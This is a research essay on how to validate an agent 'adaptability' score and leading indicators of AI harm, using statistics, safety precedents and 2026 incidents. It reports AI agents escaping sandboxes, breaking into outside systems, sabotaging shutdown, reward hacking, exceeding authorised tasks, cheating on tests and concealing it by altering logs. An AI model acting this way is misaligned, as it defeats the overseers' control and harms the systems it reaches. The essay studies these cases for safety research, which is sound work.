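The next step is to score each model before its release, using the version and harness that customers will get. If researchers score it months later, the developer may already have retrained it in response to incidents, in which case the outcome will have influenced the score. Early scoring requires the developer's agreement, which should cover every model it plans to release during the study. Otherwise, the developer could offer only the models it expects to behave well.

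The researchers register the outcome measure and the analysis before any outcome data arrive. For example, they might predict that, among agents with at least 100,000 logged runs in the 180 days after release, those with higher adaptability scores will take more unsanctioned actions per 1,000 obstacles than equally capable agents with lower scores. The registration should also state how the analysis will treat models that the developer withdraws early or never releases.

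The researchers record each agent's exposure and permissions from the day of release, along with the date of every change to its safeguards. They follow all agents for the same length of time. If they instead checked the results every month and stopped as soon as a relationship looked significant, they would have many chances to find one that isn't there.

Coders then classify the events without knowing the agents' names or scores. Software can remove names from the logs, but a coder may still recognise a model by its writing style. Researchers can check for this by asking coders to guess which model they were reading. If coders guess correctly much more often than chance, their expectations may have affected the labels.

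Finally, the researchers predict each agent's rate twice, once from general capability alone and once from both capability and the adaptability score, and compare the predictions. They should do this for agents they didn't use to fit the statistical model. One way is to fit the model without one developer's agents, predict those agents' rates, and repeat this for each developer. If the adaptability score improves predictions only for developers already in the data, it may be picking up differences between companies.

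### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

The closest precedent is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, they had its real replies graded the same way.

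OpenAI describes the forecasts for GPT-5.4 as preregistered. The researchers froze them before looking at the outcome data, but the forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release, so they were not strictly pre-release forecasts.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that previously caused trouble, did so in seven. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

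That correlation is less impressive than it looks, probably because some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every model and others are always rare. The simulation was more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. An adaptability study has to explain differences between models in the same behaviour, which is harder than telling common behaviours from rare ones.

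The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training rewards it. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system. Tools were especially hard to simulate, and the main study excluded OpenAI's coding agent and business customers, so its predictions may be less accurate for agents that meet obstacles while doing a task.

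### How many models

Fisher's transformation, which gave the interval around the correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, also shows how many models a study needs. The standard error of a transformed correlation is 1/√(n − 3) for *n* independent models. For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of that, known as 80% power, the true value must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *n*, with the transformed correlation in curly brackets, gives

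n = 3 + (2.80 / {½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]})²

For a correlation of 0.3, the transformed value is 0.31, and the formula gives about 85 models. The last column below shows what happens when the models are related:

| True correlation between score and outcome | Independent models needed | Models needed in families of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 207 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 71 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 34 |

A sixth model from one family adds less information than the first model from a new family. Sampling *m* models per family raises the number of models needed by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1) × a × b, where *a* and *b* measure how alike models in a family are in adaptability and in their rates of unsanctioned actions (0 means no more alike than models from different families, 1 means identical). The table uses families of five and sets *a* and *b* to 0.6, which gives 1 + 4 × 0.36, or 2.44. The 0.6 values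 are illustrative because nobody yet has the data to estimate them. Five agents made by running one model in five harnesses would also be closely related.

Existing studies are much smaller. AISI's July evaluation covered seven models, which would give 80% power only for a correlation of at least 0.89. Apollo Research's back-test covered 22, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.57 with the same power. This helps explain why its correlation of 0.412 between general capability and scheming was not statistically significant, and the relationship could still be real.

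Researchers will usually need even more models to show that the adaptability score helps predict the outcome after controlling for general capability. Suppose the score's correlation with the outcome is 0.5, but falls to 0.3 with that control. Detecting the 0.5 correlation requires about 29 models, while detecting the 0.3 correlation requires about 86, including one extra for the control.

Noise in the measured outcomes further increases the number of models needed. If half the variation in observed rates is chance, a true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.35 (0.5 × √0.5), and the study needs about 61 models instead of 29. Logging more runs per model would reduce that noise, but it can't substitute for including more models. A billion runs of a single agent would give a very precise estimate of its rate but no evidence about whether adaptability predicts differences between agents.

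### How many incidents

Comparing two agents is simpler. Suppose they have equal exposure and incidents are independent. If their true rates are equal, each incident is equally likely to involve either agent. If the second agent's rate is twice as high, two-thirds of the incidents should involve it. Working out how many incidents the study needs is then like working out how many flips it takes to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads two-thirds of the time.

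With the same power and significance level, the number is

N = {[1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)] / (⅔ − ½)}² ≈ 68

About 23 of these incidents would involve the first agent and 45 the second. If the first agent has one incident in 10,000 runs, each agent needs about 227,000 runs. The numbers change quickly with the size of the difference:

| Ratio of the two incident rates | Total incidents needed | Runs needed for each agent |
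|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 194 | 775,000 |
| 2 | 68 | 227,000 |
| 3 | 29 | 72,000 |

Collecting enough runs is feasible for refused and completed unsanctioned actions in a widely used product, but much less so for realised harms. If only one unsanctioned action in 1,000 causes a loss, the study would need about 227 million runs per agent to detect a doubled rate of harm.

Related incidents also provide less information than independent ones. A study that counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack separately would pass 68 after that one event.

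Comparing two agents provides little evidence that the adaptability score predicts incidents, even if their incident rates clearly differ. If the score is worthless, the agent with the higher score still has a 50% chance of having the higher incident rate. Seven separate pairs that all differ in the predicted direction would be better evidence, because a worthless score would produce that result less than 1% of the time (0.5⁷).

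### When no incidents occur

A study may find no incidents at all for some agents. If an agent has a true incident rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. An agent with no incidents in 1,000 runs could still have an incident rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a model. The upper bound is about 0.11%, which would allow roughly 1,070 cases in a million similar runs.

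Deaths caused by self-driving cars are the classic example of outcomes too rare to wait for. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than those drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

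That is the easiest case, because it assumes the cars kill nobody. Estimating their fatality rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers. If their fatality rate were 20% lower than human drivers', showing that they were safer with 80% power would take about 11 billion miles, or around 500 years for the same fleet. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

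Studying more common outcomes takes much less data. The 275 million miles needed for deaths fall to 3.9 million for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. The reason for counting unsanctioned actions instead of disasters is similar, although a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths.

In a discussion of *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage. The contributor argues that nobody would build a self-driving car without extensive precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much confidence additional driving adds to what people already had. The contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove even then. Earlier tests and safeguards could similarly provide some confidence in an agent before its release, but an adaptability score can't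 add much to that confidence until researchers know whether the score predicts anything.

Agents also accumulate exposure faster than cars. A company whose agents complete a million runs a day would reach 275 million in about nine months, but by then it may have replaced the model or changed its safeguards. For common unsanctioned actions, having too few models is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle than having too few runs. An agent's use of a borrowed login may also go unnoticed, unlike a fatal crash.

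### Extrapolating from smaller samples

Researchers may be able to estimate rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. A model can respond to the same request in different ways, so a request that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one in 1% of attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this rate the request's elicitation probability. It measures how close a model comes to misbehaving, even when a single attempt produces a safe answer.

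The method uses the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a sample. It converts each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plots the score against the logarithm of the share of requests with higher scores. For many kinds of data, the most extreme points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of requests.

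Suppose researchers give an agent 1,000 different obstacles many times each and find that one obstacle in 100 leads to a forbidden attempt at least 1% of the time, and one in 1,000 at least 5% of the time. On the straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of obstacles multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here 3.00/4.61, or 0.65. The worst obstacle in 10,000 should lead to a forbidden attempt about 14% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 28%.

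Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

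They also used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the instructions that set the model up for a job. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. In the more useful cases, where no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error was 14 points. These were forecasts of questionnaire answers, which are very different from actions such as getting past a refused login.

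The main assumption is that the sample and actual use contain the same mix of situations. Jones and colleagues tested larger numbers of requests but not changes in the kind of request. They note that attackers adapt and that users may put models to new uses. Behaviour can also change with the number of agents. A test that runs each agent alone could not reveal what the OpenAI agents did in July, when some 1,200 of them shared messages and files, and extrapolating from any number of such runs would probably have missed it too.

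Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts failed even without such a change. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and predicted the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 60.

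They trace such errors to extreme scores that depart from the straight line, or to samples that lack the kinds of request that produce the highest scores. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model misbehave, a sample of a million will probably contain none, but ten billion uses will include about 100. Better curve-fitting can't help if the ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare one. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. In two test settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. A model trained this way would need a new adaptability score, because the training might also change how it handles obstacles.

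Measuring a small probability of eliciting a behaviour also takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes steering a model towards harmful outputs and then correcting the estimate for the steering. Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training, and reverse the effect of that training until failures are common enough to count. They then use the model's word probabilities to calculate how quickly failures become rarer as the safety training is restored.

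The method's estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements for 37 of 41 targets. With about 1,000 labelled runs, it could estimate failure rates as low as one in 100,000, which might otherwise take hundreds of thousands of runs. But it requires access to both versions of the model and estimates the rate of one specified failure on given prompts. It has not yet shown similar accuracy for agents that take many steps and use outside tools.

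### How a true relationship can disappear

A study can have enough models and incidents and still miss a real relationship. One cause is that researchers compare only the leading models, whose adaptability scores may be very similar. If the relationship is linear and equally noisy at every score, narrowing the range reduces a correlation *r* to

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here *u* is the spread of scores among the chosen models divided by the spread among all models. Suppose the correlation across all models is 0.6, and the leading models' scores are half as spread out. The correlation among the leading models would be about 0.35. A study would need about 62 models instead of 20 to detect it, even though the effect of adaptability hasn't changed.

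Including older and smaller models that people still use would widen the range of scores. It would also increase the differences in general capability, so the simple correlation could rise without the adaptability score becoming more useful. This makes the comparison with general capability alone even more important in a varied group. Researchers should also report the range of scores they studied, because a weak correlation among similar models is little evidence about models outside that range.

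Safeguards can also hide the relationship because developers tend to put the strongest ones on the models that worry them most. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the company expanded monitoring and tightened filters because of the models' risk levels. If a high adaptability score leads to stronger safeguards, the agents with the highest scores may complete the fewest unsanctioned actions.

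If researchers record every safeguard change, they can split each agent's exposure into periods and compare agents only under similar safeguards. They should also count blocked attempts, since a filter usually leaves evidence of what it blocked. Counting attempts doesn't work when a safeguard removes the opportunity to make them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access. If those models then broke into no outside systems, that would show little about whether they would try with access, because they couldn't reach any.

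The strongest safeguard is to withhold a model from release. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and tended to go beyond authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what work it had done.

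NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had become less likely to give up when a task became hard. This kind of persistence is closely related to adaptability, though it is not an adaptability score. GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have combined a greater ability to get past obstacles with a greater tendency to exceed its authority, which is the combination a validation study most needs to observe. Because OpenAI never released the model, its test results can't be compared with a rate of unsanctioned actions in customer use.

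A hypothetical group of eight models shows how much this can matter. Their adaptability scores are 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75. If the developers released them all under the same safeguards, they would take 5, 7, 4, 6, 5, 6, 12 and 14 unsanctioned actions per 10,000 runs. Now suppose the developers withhold the last two:

| Treatment of the two withheld models | Correlation between score and rate |
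|---|---|
| Use the rates they would have had | 0.75 |
| Leave them out | 0.05 |
| Record their rates as zero | −0.70 |

The first row shows the true relationship, which researchers would never see. The last treatment is the worst, because it counts the developers' caution as good behaviour by the models. Leaving out the withheld models is better but still misleading, because the developers withheld them for reasons related to the outcome. Researchers should keep them in the study as cases with unknown outcomes and report how the result changes across a plausible range of rates.

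Results from GPT-6.2 Astra can't replace the missing outcome for GPT-6.1, which OpenAI shelved. OpenAI released Astra nearly two months later and worked on stronger safeguards in between. A low rate for Astra might show that those changes succeeded, but it wouldn't show what GPT-6.1 would have done. Researchers could estimate GPT-6.1's rate by running it on recorded tasks, as Williams and colleagues did with conversations. That estimate would still come from a test, and their 21-fold error shows how far a test estimate can be from the rate in actual use.

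With a staged release, a developer can observe some real outcomes before deciding whether to release a model more widely. OpenAI began the rollout of GPT-6 Astra with a limited set of organisations. A developer could go further and randomly assign the new model to half of the organisations that agree to take part, while the others keep the old one under the same permissions and safeguards. Random assignment would make differences in users and tasks less likely to explain the result. But the early group might be unusually careful, and a few weeks of limited use might reveal only fairly common actions. Developers also might not release the most worrying models even to a limited group.

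Training can also weaken the relationship by changing what the score measures. Once obstacle tasks become public, they may end up in the training data for new models, or developers may deliberately train models on similar tasks. A model could learn to get around a read-only folder without getting better at handling unfamiliar obstacles. If this affects newer models most, their scores will rise while their behaviour in actual use stays much the same.

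Researchers can reduce the effect of practice on published tasks by writing new tasks for each model and keeping them private until the follow-up ends. This doesn't change the study's design if they fix the rules for generating and marking tasks in advance. To check that the new tasks are as hard as the published ones, they can run both sets on older models that were trained before either set existed. If the older models score the same on both sets but a new model scores 80% on the published tasks and 62% on the private ones, the new model has probably benefited from seeing the published tasks or similar ones, and the researchers should use the 62%. They still won't be able to detect some practice if developers train models on so many kinds of obstacle that no new task is really unfamiliar, although a model trained that broadly may also have become more adaptable in actual use.

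## Finding warning signs before serious harm

A validation study needs dozens of agents and months of follow-up, and developers have to make decisions about new models before the study ends. In the meantime, they can look for a leading indicator, an observable warning sign of serious harm. To be useful, it must rise and fall with the risk and appear early enough for people to act.

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an alarm triggered by the destructive command would have come too late. The Hugging Face intrusion had much earlier warning signs. IST notes OpenAI's disclosure that in early May, about two months before the attack, its agents were collaborating on the plan. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of the company's agents escaped their isolated environments over several months. Two months would probably have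 been long enough to cut off the agents' internet access, but nobody was monitoring them in real time.

IST also reports that earlier OpenAI models met the same barrier, with the same weakness, and gave up trying to get out. This makes adaptability a plausible leading indicator, since a test of how agents handle unexpected barriers might have detected the change in later models before July. But this is one case, noticed only afterwards, and the later models may have been more persistent rather than more skilful.

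### Why a near miss may not be a warning

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, either because someone stopped it or because of luck. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they are an obvious candidate for a leading indicator. Safety researchers have argued for decades about whether they predict disasters.

In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that of 330 similar workplace accidents, about 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in proportion. Critics reply that the two often have different causes. In 2005 a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overflowed with fuel, leading to an explosion that killed 15 people. The company had taken its improving injury rate as a sign of safety, but a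 drop in slips and falls is little evidence that a tower won't overflow.

Some near misses do foreshadow disasters. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water. Much the same happened at Three Mile Island 18 months later, and part of the reactor core melted. The critics' point still holds, because the near miss warned only of accidents with the same cause. An agent's use of a misplaced login may be a good warning of larger break-ins but not of accidental deletions.

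Whether an attack ends as a near miss also depends on the victim's defenses. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed a human attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The same attack could have caused serious harm at a utility that had not.

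A count of near misses can even move in the opposite direction from risk. In the earlier example of two agents, the more adaptable one took 600 harmful actions that had an effect. Under the old safeguards, these would have led to 240 harms and 360 near misses. Under the new ones, they led to 60 harms and 540 near misses. The new safeguards thus raised the number of near misses by half while cutting harms by three-quarters. Researchers should therefore count all harmful actions that take effect and separately estimate how many the safeguards contain.

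A falling number of near misses is reassuring only if the monitoring still works, because the count could also fall if agents hide what they do. METR's *Updates* lists an October 2026 post arguing that, as AI systems start to cover up misbehaviour, developers should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. It also lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers found new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor the companies' own agents.

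### When the marker improves and the outcome doesn't

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, a marker that stands in for the outcome they care about. This can mislead them, because a marker can correlate with an outcome without affecting it. For example, heart-attack patients with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed those beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, on patients whose extra beats the drugs had already reduced. In results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

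The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a strict condition for a good surrogate in 1989. Once researchers know the marker, knowing whether a patient received the treatment should tell them nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker)

The heart drugs failed this condition because they raised the risk of death in a way that the count of extra heartbeats did not reflect.

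Training an agent to avoid near misses could also make them a less reliable predictor of serious harm. Suppose an agent has 100 near misses and two serious harms per million runs. Its developer trains it to avoid the kinds of near miss that its monitor detects, and the near-miss rate falls to 20 per million. If the ratio of 50 near misses to one serious harm stayed the same, we would expect 0.4 serious harms per million runs. But if both harms came from actions that the monitor doesn't detect, there would still be two. Cotra (2026) raises a similar concern in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

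An adaptability score is equally vulnerable. A developer could lower it by training an agent to give up at the first obstacle in tasks that resemble the test, but the agent might remain just as persistent elsewhere. The score could still warn of danger if developers did not try to lower it, just as extra heartbeats still identified patients at higher risk. Developers therefore have reason to keep at least one indicator out of training and to avoid using it to choose between versions of a model.

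### Indicators and warning levels

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a February report from IST, adapts a method that American intelligence agencies developed after the Second World War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. An "indicator" is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an "indication" is documented evidence that it has occurred. The report lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

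Adaptability could affect how far several of these behaviours get, although it is not on the list itself. For example, the report cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 got round an obstacle to continuing its task by sabotaging a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model.

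Indications determine the warning level:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or actual use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several research findings about the same indicator, or isolated incidents in actual use |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across deployments, two or more indicators in the same system, or indications that become more frequent or sophisticated |
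| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, corrections don't work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

In August, IST placed the summer's incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2 because the agents had reached real systems and all the incidents involved unauthorised resource acquisition. But in AISI's most serious case, IST also found deception and manipulation, bringing the total to three indicators. Under the February criteria, two in the same system can be enough for Level 3. Three in one case is among the criteria for Level 4, although the absence of known harm and the small number of incidents count against that level. Another rater could reasonably have chosen Level 3.

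This disagreement matters if a level is supposed to trigger a response. Researchers could measure the disagreement by asking several people to rate the same incidents independently, as they would with the coding sheet. The levels also have no time limit or rule for lowering them, so it is unclear whether old incidents should keep a level high after safeguards improve and the risk falls.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that timing is a serious problem because, by Level 4, dangerous systems may already be in wide use and may act too quickly for people to contain them. The framework helps people organise reports and agree on vocabulary, but it does not yet give the probability of serious harm at any level.

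### METR's testimony and developers' thresholds

On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the Hugging Face intrusion, patterns of risk across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents (Painter, 2026). According to Liu, Painter told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. Agents found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to conceal it, including by interfering with logs. The intrusion was "just an offshoot" of that effort, so a monitor that looked only for break-ins could have missed important warning signs.

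*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and incidents of unwanted behaviour. A forecaster would need all three, because capability results help estimate whether a harmful attempt would succeed, incidents show what agents attempt, and safeguard data show how often safeguards stop those attempts. Painter also warned that agents now do too much work, too quickly, for humans to supervise in detail. Companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, so any early warning sign has to be something software can detect.

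Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds that are meant to give warning. When a model reaches one, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or restrict its use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. An adaptability score could serve as an earlier threshold, because a model would presumably need to get past unexpected barriers to interfere in this way.

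The warning threshold has to be well below the dangerous level. Suppose a developer believes that an agent becomes dangerous at an adaptability score of 70 and that scores are rising by five points a month. It tests every two months and needs three months to prepare safeguards. Scores could rise by 25 points in that time, so the threshold should be no higher than 45. Allowing five points for measurement error lowers it to 40. Even then, a single new model could jump from 35 to 75 and leave no time to prepare. The developer also needs evidence that 70 is the right figure. When Apollo Research back-tested such thresholds for its own precursor tests, it did not find evidence to support them.

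### From a near miss to a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more exact way to learn from near misses. In its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, staff search reports from plants and inspectors for events that could have severely damaged a reactor's core if other things had also failed. They then calculate the probability of those other failures. If it is at least one in a million, the event normally counts as a precursor.

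The NRC counts a faulty component as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. The threshold can be higher for an event that disrupts a plant's operation, because the NRC compares the probability of core damage from that event with the probability after a specified loss of cooling at the same plant.

NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) describes, for example, a relief valve at the South Texas Project plant that failed to open on 5 October 2024 when operators used the control-room switch. Analysts estimated that the fault had raised the probability of core damage by three in a million, which made it a precursor but put it far below the one-in-a-thousand level that the NRC calls "significant". An older NRC annual report counted 138 precursors in a decade. The most recent significant one at that time was from 2002, again at Davis-Besse.

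AI researchers could do the same for an agent's near misses. Suppose that when an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project during AISI's tests, there was a 10% chance that a reviewer would accept the code, a 30% chance that automatic scans would then miss it, and a 20% chance that it would cause serious harm before anyone removed it. The probability of serious harm was 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.6%. If an ordinary borrowed login has a one-in-100,000 chance of leading to serious harm, 100 of them add up to about 0.1%. The single attempt therefore deserves more attention than all 100 logins, although a simple count of incidents would suggest the opposite. All these probabilities are invented.

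Real probabilities would be much harder to get for an AI agent than for a reactor. The NRC has a model of each plant, while nobody has a comparable model of every system an agent might reach. Unlike a stuck valve, an agent can also look for another way past a safeguard. If it can submit five different versions of its code, each with an independent 30% chance of getting past the scans, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In this example, the total probability of serious harm rises from 0.6% to about 1.7%. An adaptability score might help analysts estimate how likely an agent is to get past the next safeguard, but it would first have to predict success against real safeguards.

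The programme also has a different purpose from a validation study, which needs separate figures for each agent. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme's main aim has been to assess the risk from all operating plants together, rather than from individual plants. The NRC, too, has few actual disasters against which to check its probabilities, because severe core damage is so rare. The probabilities depend largely on the quality of its models.

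Another difficulty is that analysis can take too long. The NRC finished its analysis of the South Texas valve nearly eight months after the fault. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months. At that rate, they would almost triple before an equally slow analysis of an AI incident was ready. A rough estimate within a week, followed by a full one, would be more useful.

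Even a rough calculation would improve on current judgements. According to NPR, Cotra, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. That is an informed impression of how far the agents got, but it doesn't estimate how likely they were to go further. To do that, an analyst would have to list the remaining barriers and estimate the chance of getting past each one. AI developers could also copy the NRC's openness. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* provides a public, searchable database of every precursor since the programme began, and the NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June.

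### Testing the two links

Near misses can help validate an adaptability score only if agents with higher scores have more near misses over the same amount of use, after researchers control for general capability. Agents with more near misses must also go on to cause serious harm more often.

The little evidence on the first link is indirect and mixed. Jha and colleagues found that several kinds of unsafe workaround became more common in more capable OpenAI models, while OpenAI found in its own test that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised target less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither study compared near misses in actual use with earlier adaptability scores. The second link has essentially no data for AI agents, because too few serious harms have occurred to allow a comparison.

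Evidence for both links would still not be enough if they were weak. Suppose adaptability has a correlation of 0.5 with near misses, and near misses have a correlation of 0.5 with harm. If adaptability is related to harm only through near misses, its correlation with harm is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If it is also related to harm in other ways, the possible range is

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)] = 0.25 ± 0.75

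or from −0.5 to 1. Adaptability could therefore be associated with less harm even though both links are positive. More adaptable agents might borrow more logins, for example, while less adaptable ones delete more databases by mistake. With two correlations of 0.8, the range would be 0.28 to 1, and the relationship would have to be positive. Researchers should therefore also test directly whether adaptability scores predict harm, using the smaller harms that are common enough to count.

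A company could already run a modest test of whether agents' near misses predict later losses. It could count each agent's near misses during its first 90 days of use, then count the losses it causes, such as deleted files and interrupted services, during the next 90. It should count each type of near miss separately, because using borrowed logins might predict break-ins but not deletions. A positive result would be evidence only that near misses predict small losses.

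### Deciding whether to act on an alarm

Even a fairly accurate alarm will be wrong most of the time if serious events are rare. Suppose that 2% of model releases lead to a serious event, and that an alarm based on adaptability scores goes off for 80% of those releases and 10% of the others. All the numbers in this example are invented. In 1,000 releases, the results would be:

| | Serious event | No serious event | Total |
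|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are true. If serious events were ten times rarer, that share would be under 2%. But the alarm is still very informative, because it raises the estimated risk from 2% to 14%, and its absence lowers the risk to about 0.45%.

Whether 14% is high enough to justify action depends on the costs. If *p* is the chance of a serious event, *L* the loss it would cause, *e* the share of that expected loss the action would prevent and *C* the cost of the action, then acting is worthwhile on average when

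p × e × L > C

Suppose that delaying a release to add safeguards costs $20 million and halves the risk. The table shows how much expected loss the delay would prevent:

| What the developer knows | Chance of a serious event | Event costs $500 million | Event costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the alarm | 2% | $5 million | $100 million |
| The alarm went off | 14% | $35 million | $702 million |
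| The alarm did not go off | 0.45% | $1.1 million | $23 million |

If the harmful event would cost $500 million, the developer should delay only the releases that set off the alarm, even though 86% of those alarms are false. If it would cost $10 billion, the developer should delay every release. The adaptability score therefore affects the decision most when the possible harm is moderate. If the harm could be catastrophic, a low score is a poor reason to skip precautions, because the test misses a fifth of the dangerous releases.

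The calculation assumes that the developer knows how accurate the alarm is, which a validation study would have to establish. Suppose instead that the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the alarm works as described and a 50% chance that it goes off at random for 10% of releases. After an alarm, the chance of a serious event is then about 8.4%. For the $500 million event, the delay prevents an expected loss of $21 million, slightly more than the delay costs. If the developer is less than about 47% confident that the alarm works as described, the delay is no longer worthwhile. A validation study could therefore change the decision in either direction.

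### Acting before the evidence is in

The main argument for acting early is that some harms are irreversible. A developer that delays a safe model can release it later, but it can't undo a catastrophe. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that the recent incidents were "our warning shots" and that the next time people "may not be so lucky", as Liu reports. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. Requiring proof before acting would also favour inaction, because some of that proof would come from serious accidents.

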